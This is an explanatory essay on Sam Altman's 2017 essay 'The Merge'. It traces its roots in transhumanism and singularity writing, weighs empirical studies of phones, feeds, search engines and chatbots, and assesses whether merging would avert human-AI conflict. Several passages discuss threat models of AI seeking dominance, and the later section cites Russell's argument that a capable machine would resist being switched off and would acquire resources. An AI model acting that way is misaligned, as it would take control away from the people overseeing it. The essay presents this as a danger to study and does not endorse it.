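# Sam Altman's "The Merge" (2017) on humans and machines merging

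## What does "The Merge" argue, and which of its ideas are older?

Sam Altman, an American technology investor, published the essay "The Merge" on 7 December 2017. He argues that humans and machines have already begun to merge, and that this is probably the best outcome people can hope for once machines are smarter than humans. He uses "the merge" for any form of this union, from dependence on software to electrodes in the brain. The essay is about 700 words long and contains no data or references. Critics still quote it in 2026, largely because Altman later led OpenAI through the release of ChatGPT.

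In December 2017 that was still five years away. Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests small sums in large batches of new companies and coaches their founders. He had taken the post in 2014, according to SFist (2016). Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016) also lists him as co-chairman of OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory that he ran with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. He was still president of Y Combinator in February 2018, when Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, introduced him by that title in a podcast from Y Combinator (2018).

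Medium, an online publishing platform, invited Altman to write *The Merge*. He then copied it to his own blog "for consistency", with a line at the end thanking Medium. The feed of Altman's blog (2026) dates the post 7 December 2017, and Alex Hudson's *We're not in the merge* (2017), a critical reply on Hudson's own site, has the same date.

### The argument in order

Altman opens "The Merge" by saying that people in Silicon Valley like to guess the year in which humans and machines will merge or, if they don't, the year in which AI or a genetically enhanced species will overtake ordinary humans. He says most guesses fall between 2025 and 2075. He doesn't name anyone who made these guesses or pick a year himself, but near the end he says the merge will probably come sooner than most people think.

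The older word for this event was the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after. Altman says people stopped using the word because the prospect now feels real enough to be uncomfortable, and because it suggests a single moment, whereas the merge looks gradual and "gradual processes are hard to notice". Hudson replied that the two words mean different things. The singularity was a claim about machines and the limits of forecasting, while Altman's merge concerns what happens to human intelligence and assumes that the machines will want to take people with them. Hudson has a point, because predicting a merge assumes that humans will be part of what follows, and predicting a singularity does not.

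Altman claims that the merge had already begun a few years before he wrote. Phones direct what people do and when, he writes, while social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He says that no one person understands the algorithms behind this anymore, and that they optimize very effectively for the goals their makers set, in ways no human could have worked out. His only evidence is his own experience: he found the algorithms hard to resist and had become "extremely addicted to the internet" before he made an effort to stop.

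In a footnote, Altman adds that he expects "attention hacking" to be "the sugar epidemic of this generation". He remembers having an attention span, and says his friends' young children don't know it is something to miss. He says he is angry and unhappy more often than before, and turns less of that feeling into useful change because he is chasing "the dual dopamine hits of likes and outrage". The footnote is odd in an essay that recommends merging, because the only experience of the merge that Altman describes firsthand is one he fought against.

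Altman then describes what he calls co-evolution. The software changes people, and people improve the software and build more computing power, which the software uses to work out how to make better chips. He doubts that anyone can stop this, because he thinks science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics permit. Unless humanity destroys itself first, he expects superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces. Superhuman AI, which many writers call superintelligence, would outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A brain-machine interface, which most engineers now call a brain-computer interface (BCI), reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it, so that brain and computer can exchange information. Altman attributes doubt about all this to vanity. People base so much of their self-worth on intelligence that they believe human intelligence is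 unique, when it may be only slightly above that of other animals on a continuous scale. He suggests that an AI might consider the difference between humans and bonobos "barely worth discussing".

Altman makes the case for merging in four sentences. He argues that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it, and that humans and superhuman AI would both want to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". A merge would remove the conflict by making them "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", so he considers it "probably our best-case scenario". He does not explain why an AI would want dominance, or how joining two parties would make them care for each other.

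Altman writes that humans will be the first species to design its own descendants, and he guesses that they face two possible futures. In one, they are "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on, then hands over control and has no further role. In the other, humans work out what a successful merge looks like, though Altman does not describe one.

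At the end of the essay, Altman writes that hardware is improving exponentially, that the number of capable people in AI is also growing exponentially, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". He wants the whole world to take the subject much more seriously, because the merge requires worldwide coordination, which is slow. He doesn't propose any institution or rule for achieving it.

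### Weak and strong merges

Altman says the merge can take many forms and gives two examples: people might have electrodes put into their brains, or they might all "just become really close friends with a chatbot". These have very little in common, because someone with a close friend has not fused with the friend and can lose touch with them. It helps to give the two forms separate labels, which are not Altman's own.

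In a *weak merge*, people and software shape each other but remain separate. Examples include phones, feeds, search engines and friendship with a chatbot. A *strong merge* physically joins mind and machine. This could happen through a brain-computer interface (BCI) that carries information fast enough for the computer to work almost as part of the person's thinking, or through mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into software.

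Altman's evidence that the merge has begun supports only a weak kind of merging, but his references to a single team and designed descendants in the conclusion suggest a much stronger one. Even if phones have changed human behaviour, that is no reason to think that electrodes or uploads are coming, or that they would be welcome.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that being best friends with an AI "doesn't sound like a true merge". It infers that Altman must really mean that humans have to become digital, since an AI cannot become a biological human and there is no other way to form one team. The objection is sound, but the inference goes beyond the essay. Altman explicitly lists friendship as a merge and never mentions uploading, and a person with electrodes in the brain is still a biological human. The evidence that he had uploading in mind comes from outside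 the essay, mainly from a magazine interview the year before.

### Altman's earlier versions

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote two blog posts about what he then called superhuman machine intelligence. *Machine intelligence, part 1* described it as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The post already contained several phrases and ideas that appear in the 2017 essay, including the "double exponential" and the comparison with apes. It also shared the essay's evolutionary framing. Altman wrote that if humans are no longer the fittest species, they may go away, and that this would in a sense be the system working as designed, though as a human he felt people should fight it.

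Altman described the danger differently in 2015. He thought it more likely that a superhuman machine would not care about humans either way, and would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal that needed the same resources. He compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands without ill will. By 2017 he was describing a rival that wants to rule, and a merger is a more natural answer to a rival than to an indifferent machine.

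The sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, was about regulation. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) places it in the first week of March 2015. Altman wanted governments to monitor groups developing such systems, require safeguards such as computers cut off from any network, and fund safety research. He also asked for a longer-term plan for living alongside superhuman machines, though he said nobody had to figure it out yet. The most optimistic version, he wrote, "seems like some version of 'the human/machine merge'". VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* quoted the line the same day. Altman put the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests he had picked it up from talk around him. Later in the post he named two other hopeful outcomes. Machines might help people upload themselves and "live forever in computers",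 or they might in some way become a descendant of humanity.

Altman's 2015 regulatory proposals included the merge only as the last item. "The Merge" (2017) is entirely about it, and all that remains of the earlier proposals is a closing appeal for coordination.

Between the two, Tad Friend profiled Altman in the 10 October 2016 issue of *The New Yorker*, under the title "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online (Lashinsky, 2016, *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*). Altman told Friend, as quoted by Truthdig, "The merge has begun — and a merge is our best scenario." He said that any future without a merge would bring conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". The "full-on-crazy version" was to upload human brains into the cloud. He said of this, "I'd love that." Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, also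 quotes him as saying in the profile that humans need levelling up because their descendants will either conquer the galaxy or end consciousness in the universe for good. In a passage quoted by SFist, Altman lists an AI "that attacks us" among his friends' favourite scenarios for the end of the world, and describes the guns, gold and gas masks he keeps in case of disaster.

This earlier statement contains the whole thesis of "The Merge" fourteen months before the essay appeared. It says that the merge has begun, that it is the best option, and that the alternative is a fight. In the essay, published under his own name, Altman softened enslavement to conflict, left out uploading and his enthusiasm for it, and added the chatbot. A reader who knows only the essay will underestimate how much he liked the strong merge for its own sake.

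### Older sources

Altman credits nobody in the essay, but most of its ideas are older. Much of their history belongs to transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, popularised the word in his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*. He wrote that humanity had become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", a job it had not applied for and could not refuse. Altman's remark about a species that designs its own descendants closely resembles this idea.

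Huxley, however, wanted to use better education and surroundings, a richer inner life, and a scientific study of what human beings are capable of. His essay doesn't mention machines joining with people. He defined his new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and man may not remain man after a strong merge. The modern, technological meaning of transhumanism came later; the web page *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism* credits it to Max More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute.

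Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the boldest advocate of the idea that machines would be humanity's heirs. In *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988), he foresaw a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he insisted that this would not be oblivion. *After Life* (1989), a magazine-length adaptation, explains why. Moravec treats evolution as a history of information, carried first by DNA, blindly and slowly, and then also by nervous systems that could learn, which he considers a faster kind of evolution. On that view, it matters less whether the next carrier has a body of flesh. *Mind Children* also contains a well-known thought experiment about uploading, in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, until the mind is running in a machine.

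Moravec welcomes roughly the outcome that Altman wants to avoid, in which humanity starts digital intelligence and then gives way to it. "The Merge" calls humanity in this role a bootloader. Altman also pictures machines as humanity's offspring, but he doesn't want them to replace us. Transhumanists call the beings in both stories posthumans, meaning that they are descended from humans or made by them but are too different to count as human. Torres argues that uploaded people would be posthumans too, since they would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories directly, and that this kind of merge would therefore end the human species just as surely as replacement would.

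Altman draws most on Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. Vinge first wrote about the singularity in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, as he notes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also cited two earlier thinkers. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task, including designing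 machines, builds a better machine, which builds a better one still.

Vinge also thought the event was unstoppable. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, and unlike Altman he explained why. He argued that each advance in automation gives such a large economic, military and even artistic advantage that any country that bans it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a better argument than an appeal to the laws of physics, because something can be physically possible without people choosing to build it. Vinge still thought that people, who would set off the Singularity, had some freedom over how it starts.

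One way to use that freedom was what Vinge called intelligence amplification. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that building on the human mind would probably be easier than making a mind from scratch, and that people were already doing it, "in most cases not even recognized by its developers for what it is". He considered every improvement in people's access to information to be in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. For example, he thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Altman's merge, which is also gradual and already under way unnoticed, is recognisably the same idea 24 years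 later.

Vinge and Altman both treat everyday computing as the early stage of a union between humans and machines, but their examples show different effects. Vinge describes a scholar made more capable by a workstation, while Altman describes a phone owner who is directed by the phone and has lost their attention span. Vinge also expected the final change to come suddenly, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", whereas Altman expects it to happen gradually.

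In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil described the singularity as the union of human and machine intelligence and predicted it for 2045. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. For Kurzweil, merging chiefly means escaping the limits of biology, including death. Torres also quotes him as saying that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

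The bootloader image came from Elon Musk. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, but that it looked increasingly probable that they were. Altman's sentence repeats the image almost word for word. Musk had also proposed a merger before Altman did. At a conference in Dubai in February 2017, he argued that people would need some merger of biological and digital intelligence to avoid becoming irrelevant, and that the obstacle was the slow connection between brain and computer. By then he had founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants.

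Altman's originality is therefore fairly narrow. Huxley and Kurzweil, and Moravec in his own way, present the transformation of humanity as good in itself, something people should want even if nothing threatens them. Altman gives almost no reason of that sort in "The Merge". He promises an end to a conflict that humans might lose, not a longer life or a greater mind. Vinge doesn't fit this contrast neatly. He feared the singularity and wrote that physical extinction might not be the worst of it, but he admitted in the same essay that he might wish to become one of the superhuman beings himself. Musk openly shared the defensive motive. Altman added the claim that the defence had already started through people's phones, and the suggestion that a friendly chatbot might be enough to complete it.

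Altman had motives besides defence. He had told Friend that he would love to be uploaded. On 14 December 2017, a week after "The Merge", he complained on his blog that able people working on drugs to increase intelligence, genetic engineering and "radical life extension" were leaving San Francisco because others found their work so offensive.

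## Had a merge already begun in 2017, and was it speeding up?

Altman claimed that phones control people, feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. Researchers have tested all three claims, and ran some of the experiments before he wrote. Software influenced people in these experiments, but much less than "control", "determine" and "decide" suggest.

### Phones and what people do

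Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, treat addiction as a combination of habit and weak self-control. Habit means using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. Weak self-control means people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and recorded how long the participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

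To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes less a day for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random group a tool that blocked an app once people reached a daily limit they had chosen. Limits were optional, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which is hard to explain unless they expected to break their own resolutions without it.

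The 22 minutes understate the long-run effect, because every extra minute of use also strengthens the habit. Allcott and colleagues modeled both effects and estimated that people with no self-control problems would use these apps 48 minutes less a day, a reduction of 31%. By this estimate, people would have chosen about two-thirds of their use anyway.

The effect varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports that weak self-control added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Altman, who called himself extremely addicted, may have been among the most affected and generalised from his own experience. The experiment gives some support to his complaint about his attention span, since the people paid to cut back reported better concentration and less distraction.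 Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the experiment predated the boom in short videos, so its results may understate the problem today. According to the brief, the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. That fits Altman's remark that the algorithms pursue whatever goals their makers give them.

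### Feeds and what people feel

When Altman wrote, the best-known experiment on how feeds affect users' emotions was Facebook's own. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012 and reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). They hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another, while control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Then they counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

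When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest change was 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ), a tenth of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. Kramer and his co-authors also measured words rather than moods. Facebook had not asked users for specific consent, and the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent.

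In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked people directly how they felt. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, the team recruited 1,256 American users of X and gave them a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed for some people and added such posts for others.

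People who saw less of this material felt about two degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two degrees colder. Anger and sadness moved by roughly four to five points on a 100-point scale while people were scrolling, but this effect was no longer detectable in the survey at the end of the experiment. About three-quarters of participants reported no noticeable change in their experience of X. Altman's claim holds up best on this last point, because a small change in ranking altered people's feelings without most of them noticing it.

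A week is a short time, however, and effects might build up over years. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who already had it had no measurable effect. The likely reason is that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after it is switched off.

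This affects how to read the earlier research, some of which found no political effect when people left an algorithmic feed. An influence that has already become part of people's habits may not show up in such experiments. Even so, Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that feeds *determine* how people feel.

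### Search engines and what people think

Altman could have cited Epstein and Robertson's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015). In five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, they found that search rankings biased towards one candidate could shift such voters' preferences by 20% or more.

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) later extended this to other subjects. Epstein and Li recruited 1,137 Americans with no strong opinion on the topic being tested, which was artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality. Participants searched an imitation Google for up to 15 minutes. Some saw results sorted from most to least favourable to one side, and others saw a balanced mixture. The number of people who chose the favoured side rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% in the three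 experiments.

These percentages make the effect look larger than it was. In the AI experiment, 124 of the 246 people who saw biased results chose the side those results favoured before searching, and 155 did afterwards, a rise of 13 percentage points, from 50% to 63%. That is still a big effect for a quarter of an hour, but Epstein and Li screened out anyone with firm views and sorted the results far more strictly than an ordinary search would. They also collected the data for the AI and fracking experiments in 2016, so despite the later publication date, the results are not evidence about newer search engines.

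Robertson later led a study of real searches, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022). The team used a browser extension to record what several hundred Americans saw and clicked on Google around the 2018 and 2020 elections, and scored news sites from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). People chose more partisan news than Google showed them. In 2020 the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was 0.037 in the results Google showed them, 0.096 in the results they clicked and 0.134 in all their browsing.

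This is evidence against the idea that users passively take their opinions from the search engine. It does not refute the laboratory experiments, because a ranking that is much the same for everyone could still sway everyone.

Search has since changed in a way that favours Altman's claim. Google now puts an AI-written summary above many of its results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which examined a month of browsing by 900 Americans, reports that people clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock results pages on disputed health questions. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one moved about 0.25 standard deviations towards its position. The effects on people's intentions and policy support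 were smaller, and were statistically significant only when the summary stressed harms.

Researchers disagree about whether this makes everyone think alike. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compares 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and finds less variety in AI answers than in traditional results, in every category of information. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) is more hopeful. It describes an experiment with 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post*, some of whom saw an AI answer above the newspaper's own search results, and concludes that such answers spread readers' collective attention more widely while also increasing what they read in common. But searching one newspaper's archive is a much narrower case than searching Google.

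### Friendship with chatbots

The mildest form of the merge Altman described was friendship with a chatbot, which was hypothetical in 2017. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have since studied something like it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

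People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The conditions that the researchers assigned made little difference. At equal amounts of use, for example, people who talked by voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower for loneliness than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4, and this advantage faded with heavier use. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day with the chatbot, and all of them had one, so the trial cannot show whether having a chatbot helps or harms.

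*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, people were more likely to give the companionship a medium rating than a high or low one. Those with AI companions reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not tell which caused which. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Friendship with a chatbot has become ordinary for a minority of young people, most of whom seem to have human friends too.

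### Hudson's objection and his better signs

Alex Hudson rejected Altman's evidence on the day the essay appeared. He accepted that feeds and search engines influence people, but did not think using or deferring to a technology amounts to merging with it. A builder can measure a gap with a laser instead of a tape, and many adults trust calculators to do sums they could not do themselves. He wrote that if using tools counts, the merge has already started in crows. He also pointed out that people had made similar complaints about television's effect on politics, so some of the harm Altman described was part of much older trends.

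The objection is strong, but a feed, unlike a laser measure, changes in response to the person who uses it. The person then changes in response to the feed, as the X users did when they began to follow new accounts. Altman had this co-evolution in mind, and it justifies saying that a weak merge had begun by 2017, though most readers probably take "merge" to mean something else.

Hudson proposed looking instead for technical progress "with humans out of the loop". He saw a small example in the new moves that DeepMind's programs had found in chess and Go. He suggested watching for AI that discovers new materials, designs its own manufacturing methods or develops algorithms that get more out of existing hardware. He saw no general change in the speed of progress in mathematics, and he thought AI had not yet contributed much to writing software.

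Progress on algorithms was clear by late 2026. On 23 November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three checked, simplified and clarified the work. Earlier methods were already almost this fast, so the practical gain is probably small, but a machine had supplied the ideas that Hudson expected to come from people.

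OpenAI's figures on its own laboratory are more mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. People still chose the tasks and dealt with the failures.

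Hudson's signs have therefore begun to appear, but they measure how well machines manage alone, and he wanted to know whether people were moving closer to machines. If an AI someday did all the work on a new algorithm, including the checking, it would meet his test perfectly, but no human part would be left to merge with. That resembles the bootloader future Altman wanted to avoid. A better test of merging would be whether people and AI together keep achieving things that neither can do alone. The minimum-spanning-tree paper is a borderline case, since its three authors' contribution was to make sure that other people could trust and understand the result.

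### The double exponential

Altman's "double exponential" combined exponential growth in hardware with exponential growth in the number of capable people working on AI. Hudson disputed the first part, saying chipmakers had been "stuck at the end of Moore's Law", the old pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Even if both were true, the conclusion would not follow.

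A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Suppose that computing power and the number of researchers both double every two years. In ten years each doubles five times and so grows 32-fold, and their product grows 32 × 32 = 1,024-fold. The product is still a single exponential, but it doubles every year instead of every two years, since 2^(t/2) × 2^(t/2) = 2^t, with *t* in years.

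In a true double exponential, such as 2^(2^t), the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Suppose that a quantity doubles once a year for the first two years, twice a year for the next two, then four times a year, and so on. The difference soon becomes enormous:

| Years | Single exponential | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 6 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 8 | 256 | about 1.1 billion |
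| 10 | 1,024 | about 4.6 billion billion |

Altman would be right that AI improves double-exponentially if its percentage rate of improvement were proportional to the number of people working on it, and that number grew exponentially. This assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the speed of progress. In practice, researchers may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same computers, and the remaining problems may get harder.

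AI that improves AI could provide the missing acceleration, because software can do the work of additional researchers and each better version can do more of it. OpenAI's figures are consistent with the start of such a loop but cannot establish one. The share of tasks its agents completed doubled in seven months, but a share cannot double many more times before it reaches 100%.

The best recent evidence on pace concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. "Loss" measures the model's prediction errors, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' loss on the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss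 from computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown, so bigger computers alone are unlikely to explain the change.

Progress on this measure has clearly sped up, nine years after Altman said it would. But one large improvement in method would also produce a single jump in the rate, after which progress could continue at a faster but steady pace. To distinguish that from ongoing acceleration, METR would have to see the rate rise by a similar factor twice more.

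## Would merging save people from being outcompeted?

Faster progress makes it more likely that machines will overtake people soon, but it does not settle what people should do about it. Altman's answer was to merge. Written out in full, with one step that he leaves unstated, his argument runs like this:

1. Superhuman AI will arrive, unless humanity destroys itself first.
2. Humans and superhuman AI will both want to be the dominant species.
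3. Only one species can be dominant.
4. Humans and superhuman AI will therefore come into conflict.
5. A merge would make them one team whose members care about each other's well-being.
6. Nothing else would prevent the conflict as well.
7. A merge is therefore probably the best outcome people can hope for.

Altman's conclusion assumes that nothing else would work as well as merging, though he never writes this. Merging could prevent the conflict and still be a poor choice if people had a cheaper or safer way to prevent it.

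### Does AI have to want dominance?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who expect machines to take over the world are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, says machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, quotes and disagrees with both men in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019).

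Russell points out that a machine cannot achieve its objective if someone switches it off, and that it can usually achieve more with more resources. A sufficiently capable machine will therefore protect itself and acquire resources, whatever objective people give it. This can bring it into conflict with people even if dominance is not one of its objectives. Such a machine is closer to the indifferent one Altman feared in 2015 than to the rival species of "The Merge".

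Russell's argument supports Altman's prediction of conflict but weakens the case for merging as the remedy. In Russell's account, the danger arises because engineers give a machine a fixed objective that leaves out something people care about. His example is the social media algorithm that learns to get more clicks by changing what users want. Connecting such a machine to someone's brain would not correct its objective, and would give it a more direct way to influence that person.

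### Other ways to avoid the conflict

Altman compares merging with only two alternatives, conflict and fading away. He doesn't consider machines whose goals are compatible with people's. Stuart Russell proposes a way to build them in *Human Compatible* (2019). The machines would start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Their uncertainty would give them a reason to let people switch them off. Nobody has shown that this works for superhuman AI or that merging works.

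People could also stop before building an AI that outperforms them at everything. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, discuss systems that far surpass people in a single domain, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. A world with superhuman programs for chess, medicine and engineering need not contain a rival species. But Erler and Müller warn that such programs could make many human occupations irrelevant, and say they cannot rule out a rapid move from such programs to general superhuman AI.

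People could also refuse to build superhuman AI at all. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, considers this nearly hopeless. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that hard limits would commit governments to using violence anywhere in the world to police software, which anyone can copy for free. The alternatives he sees are putting every AI data centre under a global authority or destroying them all.

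Ball is right that finished software is hard to contain, but he also says that progress in AI depends on progress in chips. Governments can count chips and inspect data centres, so a limit on training more powerful systems should be easier to enforce than a ban on copying existing ones. The limit would still need worldwide coordination, which Altman already calls for.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell objects more bluntly that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have perhaps made a mistake somewhere along the line. One reply is that merging may not need surgery, since Altman also counts friendship with a chatbot and Ball prefers devices that people can take off. Another is that it may be too late to undo the mistake. If a few companies will build superhuman AI regardless, everyone else has to live in the world that results. The second reply was awkward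 coming from Altman in 2017, because nobody had yet built superhuman AI and he was co-chairman of a laboratory that was trying to.

### Would a merge make one team?

Humans fight each other even though they belong to one species. In Altman's account, conflict between humans and AI ends because the members of the merged team care about one another, but it is unclear how merging would make them care. If engineers can make AI care about people, then people are fairly safe without merging, and if engineers can't, putting electrodes in people's brains won't solve the problem.

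A defender of the merge could answer that an AI has a reason to keep its human partner alive if it cannot function without one. But this does not protect people from AI systems that run on their own, which might well be faster than merged ones.

The mildest reading of "one team" is AI that is well disposed towards people, as a good friend is. The argument is then hard to dispute, but it is an argument for safe AI rather than for merging.

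There was some evidence for the weak merge in 2017, but it does not make anyone a match for superhuman AI. Erler and Müller distinguish tools such as calculators, which do the work for a person, from true enhancements, which improve the person's own abilities. Someone with an excellent chatbot can produce better work without becoming harder to replace. To be safe from competition, people would have to become far more capable themselves or become part of a system that cannot work without them. Either would seem to require a strong merge.

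Even a successful strong merge might only replace conflict between humans and AI with conflict between merged and unmerged people. Ball concedes that people who merge will probably outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, fear that only the wealthiest will be able to buy enhancements, or that schools, employers and governments will require them. Erler and Müller expect the pressure to be strongest in armies, where soldiers have to obey orders. The merged and the unmerged would then want the same jobs, land and political power, and Altman's reasoning about conflict between two species would apply to them.

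### The case for keeping up

Ball's defence of merging is better than Altman's because it does not depend on a struggle for dominance. He expects everyone will soon have AI assistants that amount to a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. These assistants will deal with one another in ways their owners cannot follow in detail. He worries that people will no longer understand what is happening, even if every assistant does what its owner asks.

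Ball's model for the solution is writing, which changed what human minds could do and required no surgery. Before people could write, they had no way to look at an earlier thought, so they could hardly build long chains of reasoning. Ball hopes that AI will change people's thinking in a similar way, perhaps with the help of headsets or earphones that pick up electrical signals from the brain. Such a device might detect connections between ideas that its wearer has only half noticed, and use them to instruct an AI. It might also give AI access to tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but cannot fully explain. People would then have something of their own to contribute to the partnership.

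Ball wants each person to decide whether and how to merge, with as little direction from government as possible. He also wants a right to opt out, for example on religious or medical grounds, and strong legal protection for data from people's brains. The right to opt out worries him most, because anyone who used it would lose out to people who had merged. He thinks governments will eventually have to protect those who opt out, and he isn't sure that they can. This is a serious problem for a proposal that rests on individual choice, because people who must merge to earn a living are not really free to refuse.

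Writing is also an imperfect model, because text does nothing by itself, so people who learned to write did not have to keep up with it. Ball admits that nobody knows whether augmentation will let people keep pace with AI, but he claims that people may lose their primacy if they don't try.

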